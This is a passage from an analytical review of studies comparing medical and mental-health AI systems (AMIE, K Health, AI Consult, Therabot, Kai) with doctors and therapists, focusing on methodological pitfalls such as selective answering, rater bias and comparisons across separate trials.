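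The actors' opinions of the doctors did improve by video. In the text study they had favored AMIE on almost every scale, but by video they showed no significant preference on empathy or on how well the two sides addressed their concerns, and they leaned slightly towards the doctors for rapport. The doctors had to keep their cameras off because AMIE has no face, and this probably lowered the ratings they received. The doctors who scored the recordings still rated AMIE higher for empathy.

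Video was not entirely natural for the doctors either. They scored 39% for guiding patients through a physical examination, while AMIE scored 72%. Nagda and colleagues suggest that the doctors were following habits from the clinic, where they examine patients themselves.

*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) had earlier tested a different Google system by video and found no such lead. Three doctors equaled or beat the system on every general measure across 20 scenarios, and scored 73% for physical examination compared with the system's 51%. Trainee doctors played the patients and scored the consultations themselves, and they knew when they were talking to a doctor, which may have helped the doctors. The system was also less developed than the video version of AMIE. With only three doctors in the study, the result may also reflect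 the particular doctors chosen.

### A clinic with real patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE worked under worse conditions than the doctors. Patients with urgent concerns chatted with it before their appointments at a primary care practice in Boston. AMIE had only the chat, while the doctors could also use the patient's record and examine the patient. AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to the doctors'.

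AMIE no longer had the lead it had in the simulations, but it may still have reasoned better than the doctors while having less information. It may also have improved the doctors' diagnoses, because it told patients what they might have, and patients could have mentioned this to their doctor. The study had no group of patients who went without AMIE, so it can't show how the doctors would have done alone.

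*Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) describes a larger test, a nationwide randomized study with the US healthcare provider Included Health that was still running in August.

### Junior and senior raters

The choice of judges can also change the result. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology*, Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues (2025) had nine eye doctors compare AMIE's answers to 100 written eye cases with those of the specialists who had written the cases. The judges did not know which answers were AMIE's. One resident, one fellow (a more experienced doctor training in a subspecialty) and one consultant (a senior specialist) judged each case. Residents preferred AMIE's answer in 67% of their choices and consultants in 36%.

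Residents clearly preferred AMIE's answers and consultants clearly preferred the human ones, so if only one group had judged, the study's result would have depended on which group it was. Both groups judged the same 100 pairs, so differences between the cases can't explain the disagreement.

The residents' own diagnoses suggest that they knew enough to see AMIE's mistakes. Before seeing AMIE's answer, they put the correct diagnosis first in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for both the consultants and AMIE. The residents may have liked seeing the reasoning spelled out, while consultants may have cared more about practical decisions that come with experience. Each grade had only three judges, so one or two people's tastes could account for much of the difference.

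Both AMIE and the human authors could look things up, but the human authors had invented the cases and knew the diagnosis from the start, whereas AMIE had to work it out. The 36% therefore also doesn't show that AMIE was worse than a specialist under equal conditions.

The specialists who judged the original AMIE study had a median of five years' experience after residency, so more senior judges might have been less impressed. But the doctors who scored the video study had an average of 15 years and still favored AMIE. Researchers could test this by reporting scores separately for junior and senior judges.

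### Text as the medium patients would use

Tu and colleagues defend the chat format by saying that most people already use language models this way. That is a good reason to test AMIE by text but a weaker one for making the doctors type, because a patient who chose a doctor instead would usually see one in person or on a call. Having both sides type is realistic only where the alternative to AMIE is a doctor on a chat service, who would have had plenty of practice consulting by text.

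The video study allows a more realistic comparison because it also tested a text version of AMIE on the same 100 scenarios. The text version earned 75% of the checklist points, compared with 83% for AMIE by video and 68% for the doctors by video. AMIE's lead was therefore 7 points when each side used its likely medium (text for AMIE, video for the doctors), about half its 15-point lead when both used video. Of these figures, the 7-point lead is the closest to the gap in actual use, although the study used actors and the doctors had their cameras off.

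The gap could be smaller with real patients, because they would know they were writing to a machine. Nagda and colleagues cite research by Reis and colleagues in which people described their symptoms less well when they believed they were talking to a chatbot. In simulations, AMIE also diagnosed less accurately when the patient had poor English literacy. But doctors in a clinic may be more rushed than those in the study, which would widen the gap.

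Text may also stop being the usual way to consult an AI. The actors rated AMIE's video version 88% for ease and convenience and its text version 71%. Some still preferred text for sensitive subjects where others might overhear.

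## AI advice and clinicians' decisions in working clinics

Researchers who use simulated cases decide how long participants get. Goh and colleagues, for example, allowed one hour for up to six cases. In a working clinic, the time for each patient depends on who else is waiting. Two studies from 2025 looked at AI advice during ordinary care. One compared an AI's recommendations with physicians' decisions at a virtual urgent care service in Los Angeles. The other compared clinicians at primary care clinics in Nairobi who received AI advice with colleagues who did not.

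### Virtual urgent care at Cedars-Sinai

Before seeing a physician by video, patients of Cedars-Sinai Connect answer about 25 questions in a five-minute chat. An AI system from the company K Health combines the answers with the patient's medical record, ranks possible diagnoses and recommends prescriptions, tests and referrals. The system is a set of statistical models trained on medical records, with added rules from clinical guidelines, rather than a language model. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) compared its recommendations with the physicians' decisions.

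The researchers started with 1,023 visits from about a month in the summer of 2024. They kept the 733 with respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms, because earlier work had shown that the AI was accurate on these. They then removed 94 visits with incomplete records, 133 in which the AI had withheld its recommendations and 45 that a physician had not handled, which left 461 visits.

In 262 of the 461 visits, the physician's decisions matched the AI's on every point. Four experienced physicians judged the other 199 visits and a random 85 of the matching ones, which the researchers weighted to represent all 262. At least two judges reviewed each of these visits, spending about 20 minutes on the chat, the transcript of the call and both sets of decisions. If their scores were more than one step apart, a third judge joined them to discuss the visit.

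| Rating | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The AI scored higher in 20.8% of visits and the physicians in 11.3%, with equal scores in the rest. The published figures imply that about two thirds of the AI's net lead came from urinary symptoms, which made up a fifth of the visits. Its lead was small for respiratory symptoms (15.9% against 11.7%), and it had none for vaginal symptoms. The judges' examples include physicians who treated recurrent urinary infections without ordering a urine test. This departs from guidelines, but a physician on a video call may have a patient who wants treatment that day and doesn't want to travel to a laboratory, whereas the AI never had to persuade anyone.

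The judges knew which recommendations came from the AI. K Health paid for the study, and its employees helped with the judging. The ratings also involved a good deal of opinion, since 114 of the 199 disagreements needed a third judge. Shahriar, in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, asks why experts disagreed so much about such simple complaints and whether the AI or the physicians gained from the discussions, but Zeltzer and colleagues don't report either.

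### Visits without a recommendation

When the AI estimated a moderate chance that the patient needed an emergency department, it withheld its recommendations and suggested only that the physician consider an emergency referral. This happened in 133 of the 639 visits with complete records (21%). Such selective answering can make a system look better than it is.

Suppose a clinic has 80 simple visits and 20 difficult ones. Physicians and the AI each get 80% of the simple visits right. Physicians get 60% of the difficult ones right, and the AI gets 30%.

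| Visits counted | Physicians | AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 for both sides | 76% | 70% |
| All 100 for physicians, only the 80 simple ones for the AI | 76% | 80% |
| Only the 80 simple ones for both sides | 80% | 80% |

Dropping the AI's difficult visits raises its average by 10 points, so it leads the physicians by 4 points instead of trailing them by 6. Dropping difficult visits for both is fairer, but it still hides the physicians' advantage.

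The Cedars-Sinai comparison corresponds to the last row, because the researchers removed the 133 visits for both sides. The AI's lead therefore doesn't come from scoring the physicians on harder visits. But the comparison doesn't measure how either side does when the urgency is unclear. Across the 461 visits, the AI had about 46 more optimal ratings than the physicians. To cancel that lead, the physicians would have had to beat the AI by roughly 35 percentage points on the 133 missing visits. That is a large gap, but the AI's confidence was lowest on those visits.

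Dinerstein (2025), in *Is the Chatbot Smarter Than Your Doctor?*, writes that the researchers excluded any visit where the AI might have struggled. This overstates the exclusions, since the judges rated about 14% of the AI's recommendations in the remaining visits inadequate or potentially harmful.

Leaving out the withheld cases makes sense if the AI only advises, because a clinician saw every patient. It makes less sense if a clinic wants to know whether the AI could replace its physicians, since someone would still have to see the withheld fifth. Physicians may also be able to recognize when they are uncertain, which is part of good judgement, so a more equal comparison would let them decline a fifth of their visits too.

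### Whether the physicians had read the advice

The physicians had to scroll down to see the AI's recommendations, and nobody recorded whether they did. In ConsultantLive's *Cedars-Sinai Study Finds AI Tool Could Improve Care*, Caroline Goldzweig, a senior researcher on the study, calls this its "major uncertainty."

The meaning of the 10-point gap in optimal ratings depends on how many physicians scrolled down to the AI's advice. If few did, the study comes close to comparing the AI with unaided physicians. If most did, it compared the AI with physicians who had its help, and some of the 262 matching decisions may simply be advice that they accepted. Unaided physicians might then have scored lower, which would make the AI's lead over them larger than 10 points. Many of the disagreements would also be cases where a physician had considered the advice and rejected it.

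The physicians also had an advantage in information. The AI made its recommendations before the call, while the judges rated them after reading what the patient said during it. Some patients mentioned a recent Covid-19 infection only on the call, and in other cases the video showed something that had not come up in the chat, such as bleeding on the surface of the eye. An AI that updated its advice after the call might have scored higher. However, the AI could search the whole medical record in moments, and Zeltzer and colleagues suggest that it may have found details there that a physician would not readily notice.

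### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its tool AI Consult, which runs on GPT-4o, checks an officer's notes at several points in a visit, such as after the officer enters a diagnosis or a prescription. A green mark means no concerns and a yellow bell means moderate ones. A red pop-up warns of a safety problem. The officer must acknowledge it before continuing but can ignore the advice.

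Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the introduction of AI Consult in 15 Penda clinics. OpenAI funded the study, and its staff took part in the analysis. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians in each clinic to receive AI Consult. For the others it ran silently, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have received. The comparison group could not have read the advice, so the study avoids the main uncertainty at Cedars-Sinai.

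The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error, a broad definition that includes minor dosing mistakes.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% |
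| Tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% |

The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% to 29% of visits, and treatment errors from about 57% to 50%.

Some of this improvement may have come from coaching rather than the advice. The table covers seven weeks in March and April 2025. In the month before, when clinicians had the tool but little coaching, the reductions were only 6% for diagnosis and 4% for treatment, and both could be due to chance. Penda was also still speeding up the software that month, because slow responses had been delaying the advice. From March, it appointed a champion in each clinic and told each clinician with the tool how their response to red alerts compared with their colleagues'. Clinicians without the tool did not get this feedback, so the later results measure the tool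 and the coaching together.

The raters also saw only the notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones. By the end, their typical note had about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Some clinicians may have given the same care but recorded more of it. That could explain much of the improvement in history-taking, but it is a weaker explanation for the drop in inappropriate medicines, from 59.4% of visits to 52.3%.

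### Treatment quality and the clinician's time

Visits with AI Consult also took 26% longer, with a median attending time of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without the tool. The tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits, so at 3.4 extra minutes per visit, each prevented error took roughly 48 minutes of clinicians' time, though the tool also prevented other errors in that time. Part of the benefit could come from the extra time itself, since a pop-up makes a clinician stop and reread the notes, which may help regardless of the advice.

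Korom and colleagues plotted treatment quality, as scored by GPT-4.1, against attending time for visits of up to 30 minutes, grouped into five-minute intervals. Among visits of the same length, clinicians with AI Consult made fewer treatment errors than those without it. The researchers take this as a sign that the tool reduces errors even after controlling for visit length.

A graph of treatment quality against visit length can't show how much treatment would improve if clinicians had more time, because complicated patients take longer. Suppose simple visits last 10 minutes and have errors in 30% of cases, complicated visits last 20 minutes and have errors in 50%, and five more minutes would lower either rate by 10 percentage points. The graph would show errors rising with visit length, even though more time would reduce errors in both kinds of visit. Penda's data show signs of this problem.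 Visits in which AI Consult ran many checks tended to be long and had more treatment errors.

Differences between clinicians can have the opposite effect. If careful clinicians take longer and make fewer mistakes, the graph will exaggerate how much an extra five minutes would help a hasty one.

Comparing visits of equal length wouldn't make the comparison fair either, because AI Consult itself lengthens visits. A 16-minute visit with the tool may include three minutes of dealing with alerts, leaving a problem that would have taken 13 minutes without it. The visits with the tool would then involve easier patients on average, and could have fewer errors even if the advice were useless. The scoring may add to the difference, since the overall reduction in treatment errors was larger when GPT-4.1 rated the visits (21.5%) than when physicians did (12.7%). Korom and colleagues note that clinicians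 whose notes are checked by one language model may learn to write notes that another rates highly.

Random assignment doesn't isolate the effect of time, because it gave one group both the advice and the longer visits. To separate the two effects, Penda would have had to give some clinicians longer appointments without the tool.

### Better notes without longer visits

A randomized trial in the same network offers some evidence that the extra minutes were not essential. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, although consultations tended to run slightly longer with the tool. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits still rated the AI group higher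 on both diagnoses and treatment plans, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for each. The advice can evidently improve these ratings with almost no extra time, though the two studies may have measured time differently.

NIHR Birmingham BRC's announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), treats the ratings as evidence of better decisions. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so a better note may partly reflect the AI's wording. The researchers found no significant improvement in the specific decisions they looked at, such as whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics or whether officers started treatment for high blood pressure.

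Patients did not clearly do better either. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose officer had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated failure rate was lower with the tool, but the results were compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, and some officers in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool.

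### Ignored alerts and unneeded referrals

Studying AI in real care can show whether clinicians use good advice, which testing the AI alone cannot. In the trial, expert reviewers judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. An AI that does very well on written cases could therefore still change little in a clinic.

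Real clinics also see many patients with minor illnesses, who were not included in the hard published cases used to test MAI-DxO. At Cedars-Sinai, the most common reason for rating a physician above the AI was that the AI had sent someone, such as a healthy young person with Covid-19, to an emergency department unnecessarily. But physicians missed necessary in-person referrals more often than the AI did, so its caution also had benefits.

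Patients' reports are less useful for judging medical decisions. In the first Penda study, 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients probably wanted a medicine they didn't need and looked for it elsewhere when the officer refused.

Credit is also hard to divide between clinician and tool. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have missed an infant's heart defect "on any other day" and credited AI Consult with helping her catch it. She heard the abnormal sound through a stethoscope, which the tool can't use. Her account is evidence that the two worked well together, but it can't establish which has better judgement.

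## Chatbots and counselors, in rated replies and in treatment trials

In the Nairobi clinics, the AI advised clinicians, who then treated the patients themselves. In counseling, researchers have compared chatbots with human counselors. In some studies, judges rate one written reply from each. These studies can make conditions fairly equal, but they don't show how well a course of treatment works. In others, people use a chatbot for weeks, and researchers measure whether their depression or anxiety improves. These trials measure what clients care about, but the conditions differ because a chatbot is available at any hour and a therapist sees clients by appointment.

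### Therapists with a month to reply

Many of the doctors in the message studies were in a hurry. *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) removed much of that disadvantage by giving 13 experts a month to answer nine vignettes each (short written descriptions of a couple's problem). Most of the experts were clinical psychologists, and nine had a background in couple therapy. All of them knew that their replies would compete with ChatGPT's, which ran on GPT-4. The experts then voted on one another's replies, and only the winning reply to each of the 18 vignettes entered the comparison. The research team also picked the best of several ChatGPT replies.

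A panel of 830 Americans scored the replies on five questions, such as whether the reply was caring and whether a good therapist would say it. On a scale from 5 to 35, ChatGPT's replies averaged 27.7 and the therapists' averaged 26.1. Hatch and colleagues report the difference as 1.63 standard deviations, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 1.6 points. They list a standard deviation of about 3.1 points for predicted ratings, which would make the gap about half a standard deviation.

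The panel members could barely tell who had written each reply. They correctly identified 56% of the therapists' replies and 51% of ChatGPT's, when random guessing would give 50%. But the replies they attributed to therapists received very different scores from those they attributed to ChatGPT.

| | Rater thought a therapist wrote it | Rater thought ChatGPT wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's replies | 30.0 | 25.5 |
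| Therapists' replies | 28.8 | 22.7 |

The columns differ by 4 to 6 points and the rows by only 1 to 3. The larger difference between columns could reflect a strong prejudice against ChatGPT, but it could also arise because the raters formed their own beliefs about who wrote each reply, and some may have decided that a reply they liked must have come from a person.

ChatGPT's replies were 1.91 times as long as the therapists'. Hatch and colleagues did not adjust the panel's ratings for length, but they did adjust a second set of scores from a language-analysis program. After they controlled for length and for the number of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, ChatGPT's lead on empathy fell from 0.75 to 0.25 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.73 to 1.18. There were only 36 replies, so that result is compatible with a large lead for either side. ChatGPT's lead on cultural competence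 grew slightly.

Lack of time is unlikely to explain this gap, because the therapists had a month to write nine short replies, although Hatch and colleagues don't report how much of it they used. The instructions may have mattered more. ChatGPT's prompt defined the qualities a good reply should have, including empathy, a working alliance with both partners and respect for cultural differences, and the panel's questions were about much the same qualities. The therapists knew that raters would judge these qualities, but Hatch and colleagues don't describe giving them the definitions. Differences in length and instructions could each account for some of ChatGPT's lead.

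### Crisis volunteers and harassment cases

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants, who read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one human reply and one from GPT-4. In the first two experiments, the human replies came from five laypeople whom the researchers had picked from ten for their compassionate answers. In the other two, they came from five trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis line.

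In the third experiment, participants rated GPT-4's replies at 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the crisis volunteers' at 3.47. They chose GPT-4's reply 74% of the time without labels and 62% of the time when labels showed which reply was which. The lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones in all four experiments.

The volunteers did no better than the selected laypeople. Ovsyannikova and colleagues connect this with the pressures of helpline work, such as lack of time and severe cases, which can wear down compassion. But the volunteers wrote these replies for a study, away from those pressures. A simpler explanation is that they were trained for telephone calls, where they listen, ask questions and hear how the caller reacts. Writing one message to a stranger uses few of those skills, much as typing held back the doctors who were compared with AMIE. The researchers also don't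 adjust for the length of the replies.

In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) asked a much larger group of experts to advise someone who had received an abusive comment online. The 216 counselors, psychologists and psychiatrists had an average of almost 15 years' experience. The comments ranged from "You're an idiot" to a wish for the person's death. Another 604 people without training and four language models also gave advice. In a second study, 431 participants imagined receiving one of the comments and read one reply from GPT-4o, one from an expert and one from a layperson.

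Participants felt more heard by GPT-4o than by the experts (5.43 against 4.15 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.82 standard deviations). They also felt better able to cope (5.45 against 3.83). GPT-4o's replies were longer on average, but controlling for length did not change the results, and length did not predict the ratings. GPT-4o's lead also held among the 239 participants who had experienced online harassment.

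The experts scored no higher than the laypeople on any of these measures. Either years of practice don't improve a reply like this, or the task gave the experts no chance to use their experience. A therapist would normally want to know who sent the comment, whether it had happened before and how the client was taking it. The scales also rewarded advice to take action. Bergner and colleagues treat "action orientation" as one of three signs of good listening, and the models' replies contained 5.6 coping strategies on average, compared with 1.3 in the human replies. More than half of the experts' suggestions were to ignore the comment, block the sender or otherwise keep a distance. That may be sound advice about an anonymous insult, but it is unlikely to score well on action orientation.

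The results also depended heavily on the judge. Before recruiting participants, Bergner and colleagues had GPT-4o score all the replies. It rated the models' replies 3.2 points higher than the experts' for taking the other person's perspective. On a scale of the same length, the human participants rated GPT-4o's replies 0.7 points higher than the experts'. The two sets of replies were not identical, but GPT-4o's gap was more than four times as large, which is a good reason to distrust comparisons scored only by a model.

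### A popular template

*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of such studies by Ong and colleagues, in which all 19 estimates favored AI, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. With a lead of that size, a randomly chosen AI reply has about a 65% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen human one.

To find out what people were responding to, Gueorguieva and colleagues divided supportive writing into ten "tactics", such as paraphrasing what the person said, validating their feelings, giving advice, asking questions and disclosing a similar experience. They then marked where each tactic occurred in replies to Reddit posts, 3,265 from six models and 1,290 from people.

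Most of the models' replies followed one template. A reply might open with "I'm so sorry to hear that" before it paraphrased the problem and validated the person's feelings, sometimes with a few encouraging words. Advice and information followed, alternating with further reassurance. In the first of two samples, this template fitted 83% to 90% of the models' replies and 40% of those by hired writers with a background in psychology. In the second, it fitted 60% to 83% of the models' replies and 6% of those by Reddit users. Where it fitted a model's reply, it covered at least 81% of the text.

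The first sample also rules out length as the reason for the models' higher empathy ratings. The hired writers and GPT-4 Turbo both averaged 234 words, and the other two models averaged 147 and 166. Raters still found all three models more empathic than the writers, by 0.37 to 0.45 standard deviations.

The template of acknowledging a person's feelings before giving advice is a better candidate. It is a good way to write a first message, and models follow it nearly every time, while people do so unevenly. But the comparison exaggerates the difference in variety, because the human replies came from many writers and each model is in effect a single writer. A client sees one counselor, who may also have favorite phrases and a usual order of doing things. To find out whether models are more repetitive, researchers would have to compare fifty replies from one model with fifty from one counselor.

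### What a first reply can't test

These studies use single replies, so they hardly call for patience. Nobody returns for the fourth week with the same argument, and no counselor has already seen six clients that day. If models have a structural advantage in patience, they have little chance to show it here. Readers also have no chance to tire of formulaic replies. Someone may find "it's completely understandable that you feel this way" kind the first time but stop believing it after reading it every evening.

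These effects work in opposite directions. Suppose raters give a chatbot's first reply 4.2 and a counselor's 3.7. If the chatbot's rating falls by 0.1 points with each further reply because the pattern becomes familiar, and the counselor's falls by 0.02, the counselor is rated higher by the eighth reply. If instead the chatbot's rating stays the same and the counselor's falls by 0.05 points each time through fatigue, the chatbot's lead has almost doubled by the tenth. A study of first replies would find a lead of 0.5 in both cases.

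Ovsyannikova and colleagues may already have data that would show whether GPT-4's appeal fades within a session. In three of their experiments, each participant read ten pairs of replies, so they could compare the ratings of early and late pairs. This would be a weak test, since the ten problems belonged to different people.

Clients may not always need endless patience. A counselor who points out that a client has made the same complaint five weeks in a row may annoy the client but also help them. Treatment depends on questions and answers, yet the models in the template study asked a question in only 1% to 11% of replies in the first sample.

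### The Therabot trial

Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, tested Therabot, a language model that their team at Dartmouth College had trained on dialogues written or selected by experts. They recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list, a comparison group that gets no treatment until the study ends. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

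National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* gives depression results on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

| Average fall in depression score | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

After four weeks, Therabot's users had also improved more than the comparison group, by 0.84 standard deviations on anxiety and 0.82 on concerns about weight. These are large effects for a chatbot. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress and Promoting Health*, a meta-analysis of studies in adolescents and young adults, found an average effect of 0.37 on anxiety.

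Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), leads with a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms, which describes only the people who had Therabot. People on the waiting list also improved, by more than half as much over the eight weeks. People tend to join a study when they feel especially bad, and many would have felt better two months later anyway. About a quarter of the participants were also receiving other treatment. The benefit of having Therabot is the difference between the groups, which was 3.71 points after eight weeks. That is still worthwhile, but it is less than half of the improvement users experienced.

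Even the difference between the groups may not be due only to the conversations. Participants knew which group they were in and scored their own symptoms, so hope could have improved the chatbot group's scores, and disappointment could have worsened those of the people waiting. Some of those waiting may also have put off seeking other help. However, 17 participants were already receiving both medication and psychotherapy, which would leave less for a chatbot to improve.

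*Anna vs. Judith*, a trial of two AI-guided therapies for social anxiety, shows how misleading improvement within one group can be. People using the two programs improved by 0.79 and 0.72 standard deviations, but people on the waiting list improved by 0.54. Neither program was significantly better than waiting at the end of treatment, though one was significantly better a month later.

### Better than waiting and as good as a therapist

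Nicholas Jacobson, the Therabot study's senior author, told Dartmouth that the results were comparable to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy". The trial had no therapists, so the comparison must rest on other studies. It depends on this sum:

chatbot − therapist = (chatbot − waiting list) − (therapist − waiting list)

The Therabot trial measured Therabot's advantage over a waiting list. Therapists' advantage over a waiting list has to come from another trial with other patients, who were recruited differently and often treated for longer. Subtracting one advantage from the other gives a valid comparison only if therapists would have had the same advantage over the waiting list in Therabot's trial, and nobody tested that.

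Another trial illustrates the risk. Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, followed patients who had referred themselves for talking therapy or been referred by London doctors. The control group received an average of about six sessions in 12 weeks, and its depression score fell by 2.59. The score of Therabot's waiting-list group fell by 2.63 in four weeks. The reasoning behind the "gold-standard" remark would imply that a month on Therabot's waiting list is as good as six sessions of therapy. The London trial had excluded people with more severe symptoms, who have more room to improve, and differences like this make results from separate trials hard to compare.

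A claim of equivalence also needs a margin, a difference too small to matter to patients. Researchers choose the margin in advance, treat some patients with each method and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. Therabot might well pass such a test. Its waiting-list result makes the test worth running but doesn't show how it compares with a therapist, because a chatbot can beat waiting by 3.5 points whether a therapist would beat waiting by 1 point or by 6.

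### Trials that included human therapy

The Ukrainian chatbot Friend did worse than human therapists in a trial of 104 women in war zones who had anxiety disorders (*The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, 2025). Half the women used Friend for daily support, and the other half had three 60-minute psychotherapy sessions a week.

| Reduction in anxiety | Friend | Therapists |
|---|---|---|
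| Hamilton scale | 30% | 45% |
| Beck scale | 35% | 50% |

The trial's abstract attributes the therapists' better results to their emotional depth and adaptability. But three hours of therapy a week is about three times what most clients get, so this time the therapists may have had the better conditions. The abstract describes the dose of the chatbot, Friend, only as daily support. With 180 minutes a week, the therapists reduced anxiety on the Hamilton scale one and a half times as much as Friend did. If the women used Friend for less than 120 minutes a week, it reduced anxiety more per minute than the therapists did. That would not make Friend the better treatment, because the first hour of help probably does more than the third. The trial also had no untreated group, so some of the improvement in both groups may have come with time.

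It is also unclear how far the results for Friend apply to current AI. The trial report describes it as AI-powered, but *Preventing common mental health problems in war-affected populations* describes a Ukrainian self-help chatbot of the same name that follows a fixed decision tree. If the two are the same, the therapists outperformed a program far simpler than a language model.

A larger trial from Israel, by contrast, favored the chatbot. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms and Digital Therapeutic Alliance* (2026), randomly assigned 995 distressed students to a chatbot called Kai, to face-to-face group therapy or to a waiting list. After 12 weeks, anxiety on a 0-to-21 scale had improved by 2.17 points more in the Kai group than in the therapy group, and by 2.15 points more than in the waiting-list group.

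Those two numbers are nearly identical because group therapy had no measurable effect on anxiety. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports on 977 students in what appears to be the same trial. During a period of national stress, average anxiety fell from 7.2 to 6.3 with Kai but rose from about 7.5 to 8.7 in both the group therapy and waiting-list groups. Outperforming group therapy on anxiety was therefore no harder than outperforming a waiting list. Depression is a better test because group therapy did reduce it. Kai's advantage over group therapy on depression was only 0.65 points, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.30, and did not meet the study's stricter standard for significance.

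The students received different kinds of support as well as different amounts. Dolan (2026) reports in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* that licensed psychologists led a 90-minute group session every week, for a total of 18 hours over the trial. Students using Kai could message it whenever they wanted and did so about three times a week, or roughly 36 times in all. According to a news release on EurekAlert!, Kai also sent daily check-ins and exercises, and a human support team was on call around the clock. The trial therefore compared weekly group sessions with private, frequent and partly human support. Anat Shoshani, who led the trial, is also chief psychologist at the company behind Kai.

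At the end of the 12 weeks, 61% of Kai's users were still active. This is some evidence against the worry that users soon tire of a chatbot's manner, at least for the majority who stayed. The other 39% may have become bored, felt better or stopped for unrelated reasons.

### Availability as part of the treatment

Shoshani told Dolan that constant availability probably explains Kai's effect on anxiety, because anxiety builds at night or before a difficult conversation, when no therapist is there. This is plausible, and the Dartmouth researchers also noticed that people sometimes used Therabot more in the middle of the night. Neither trial can confirm this explanation, because everyone who had the chatbot had it at all hours.

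Availability can change how much help people get and when they get it. Therabot's users spent an average of six hours with it, which Dartmouth equates to about eight therapy sessions. A weekly therapist would have provided about the same amount over the trial's eight weeks. But the average user spread those hours over 24 days, about 15 minutes at a time. If availability helped in that trial, the timing of the help is a more likely reason than the amount.

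Researchers could equalize availability by opening the chatbot for only one 45-minute session a week. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weekly therapist improves depression scores by 7 points, a chatbot that is always open by 8, and the same chatbot with weekly sessions by 5. The chatbot does 1 point better than the therapist as deployed but 2 points worse under equal conditions, so constant access adds 3 points to the chatbot's result.

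The trial with weekly sessions would show whether an hour with the chatbot is as good as an hour with a therapist. It would not measure what clients gain from the chatbot as it is normally offered, because no company would limit access to a weekly appointment. A trial with open access would measure that gain but would not show what caused it. Only a trial with all three groups would answer both questions.

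Therapists could also answer messages between sessions, which would narrow the difference in availability without removing it. Another option is to compare two chatbots. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. Both chatbots are available at all hours, so availability can't explain a difference between them. The therapy chatbot's users did slightly better on depression and anxiety, but the differences between the groups were not significant in this small pilot.

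More time with a chatbot doesn't necessarily cause more improvement. In the Israeli trial, lonely students used Kai about twice as much as others, and their heavier use statistically accounted for their larger drop in anxiety. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, and students who felt Kai was helping had a good reason to continue. Improvement may therefore have led to more use, as well as more use leading to improvement.

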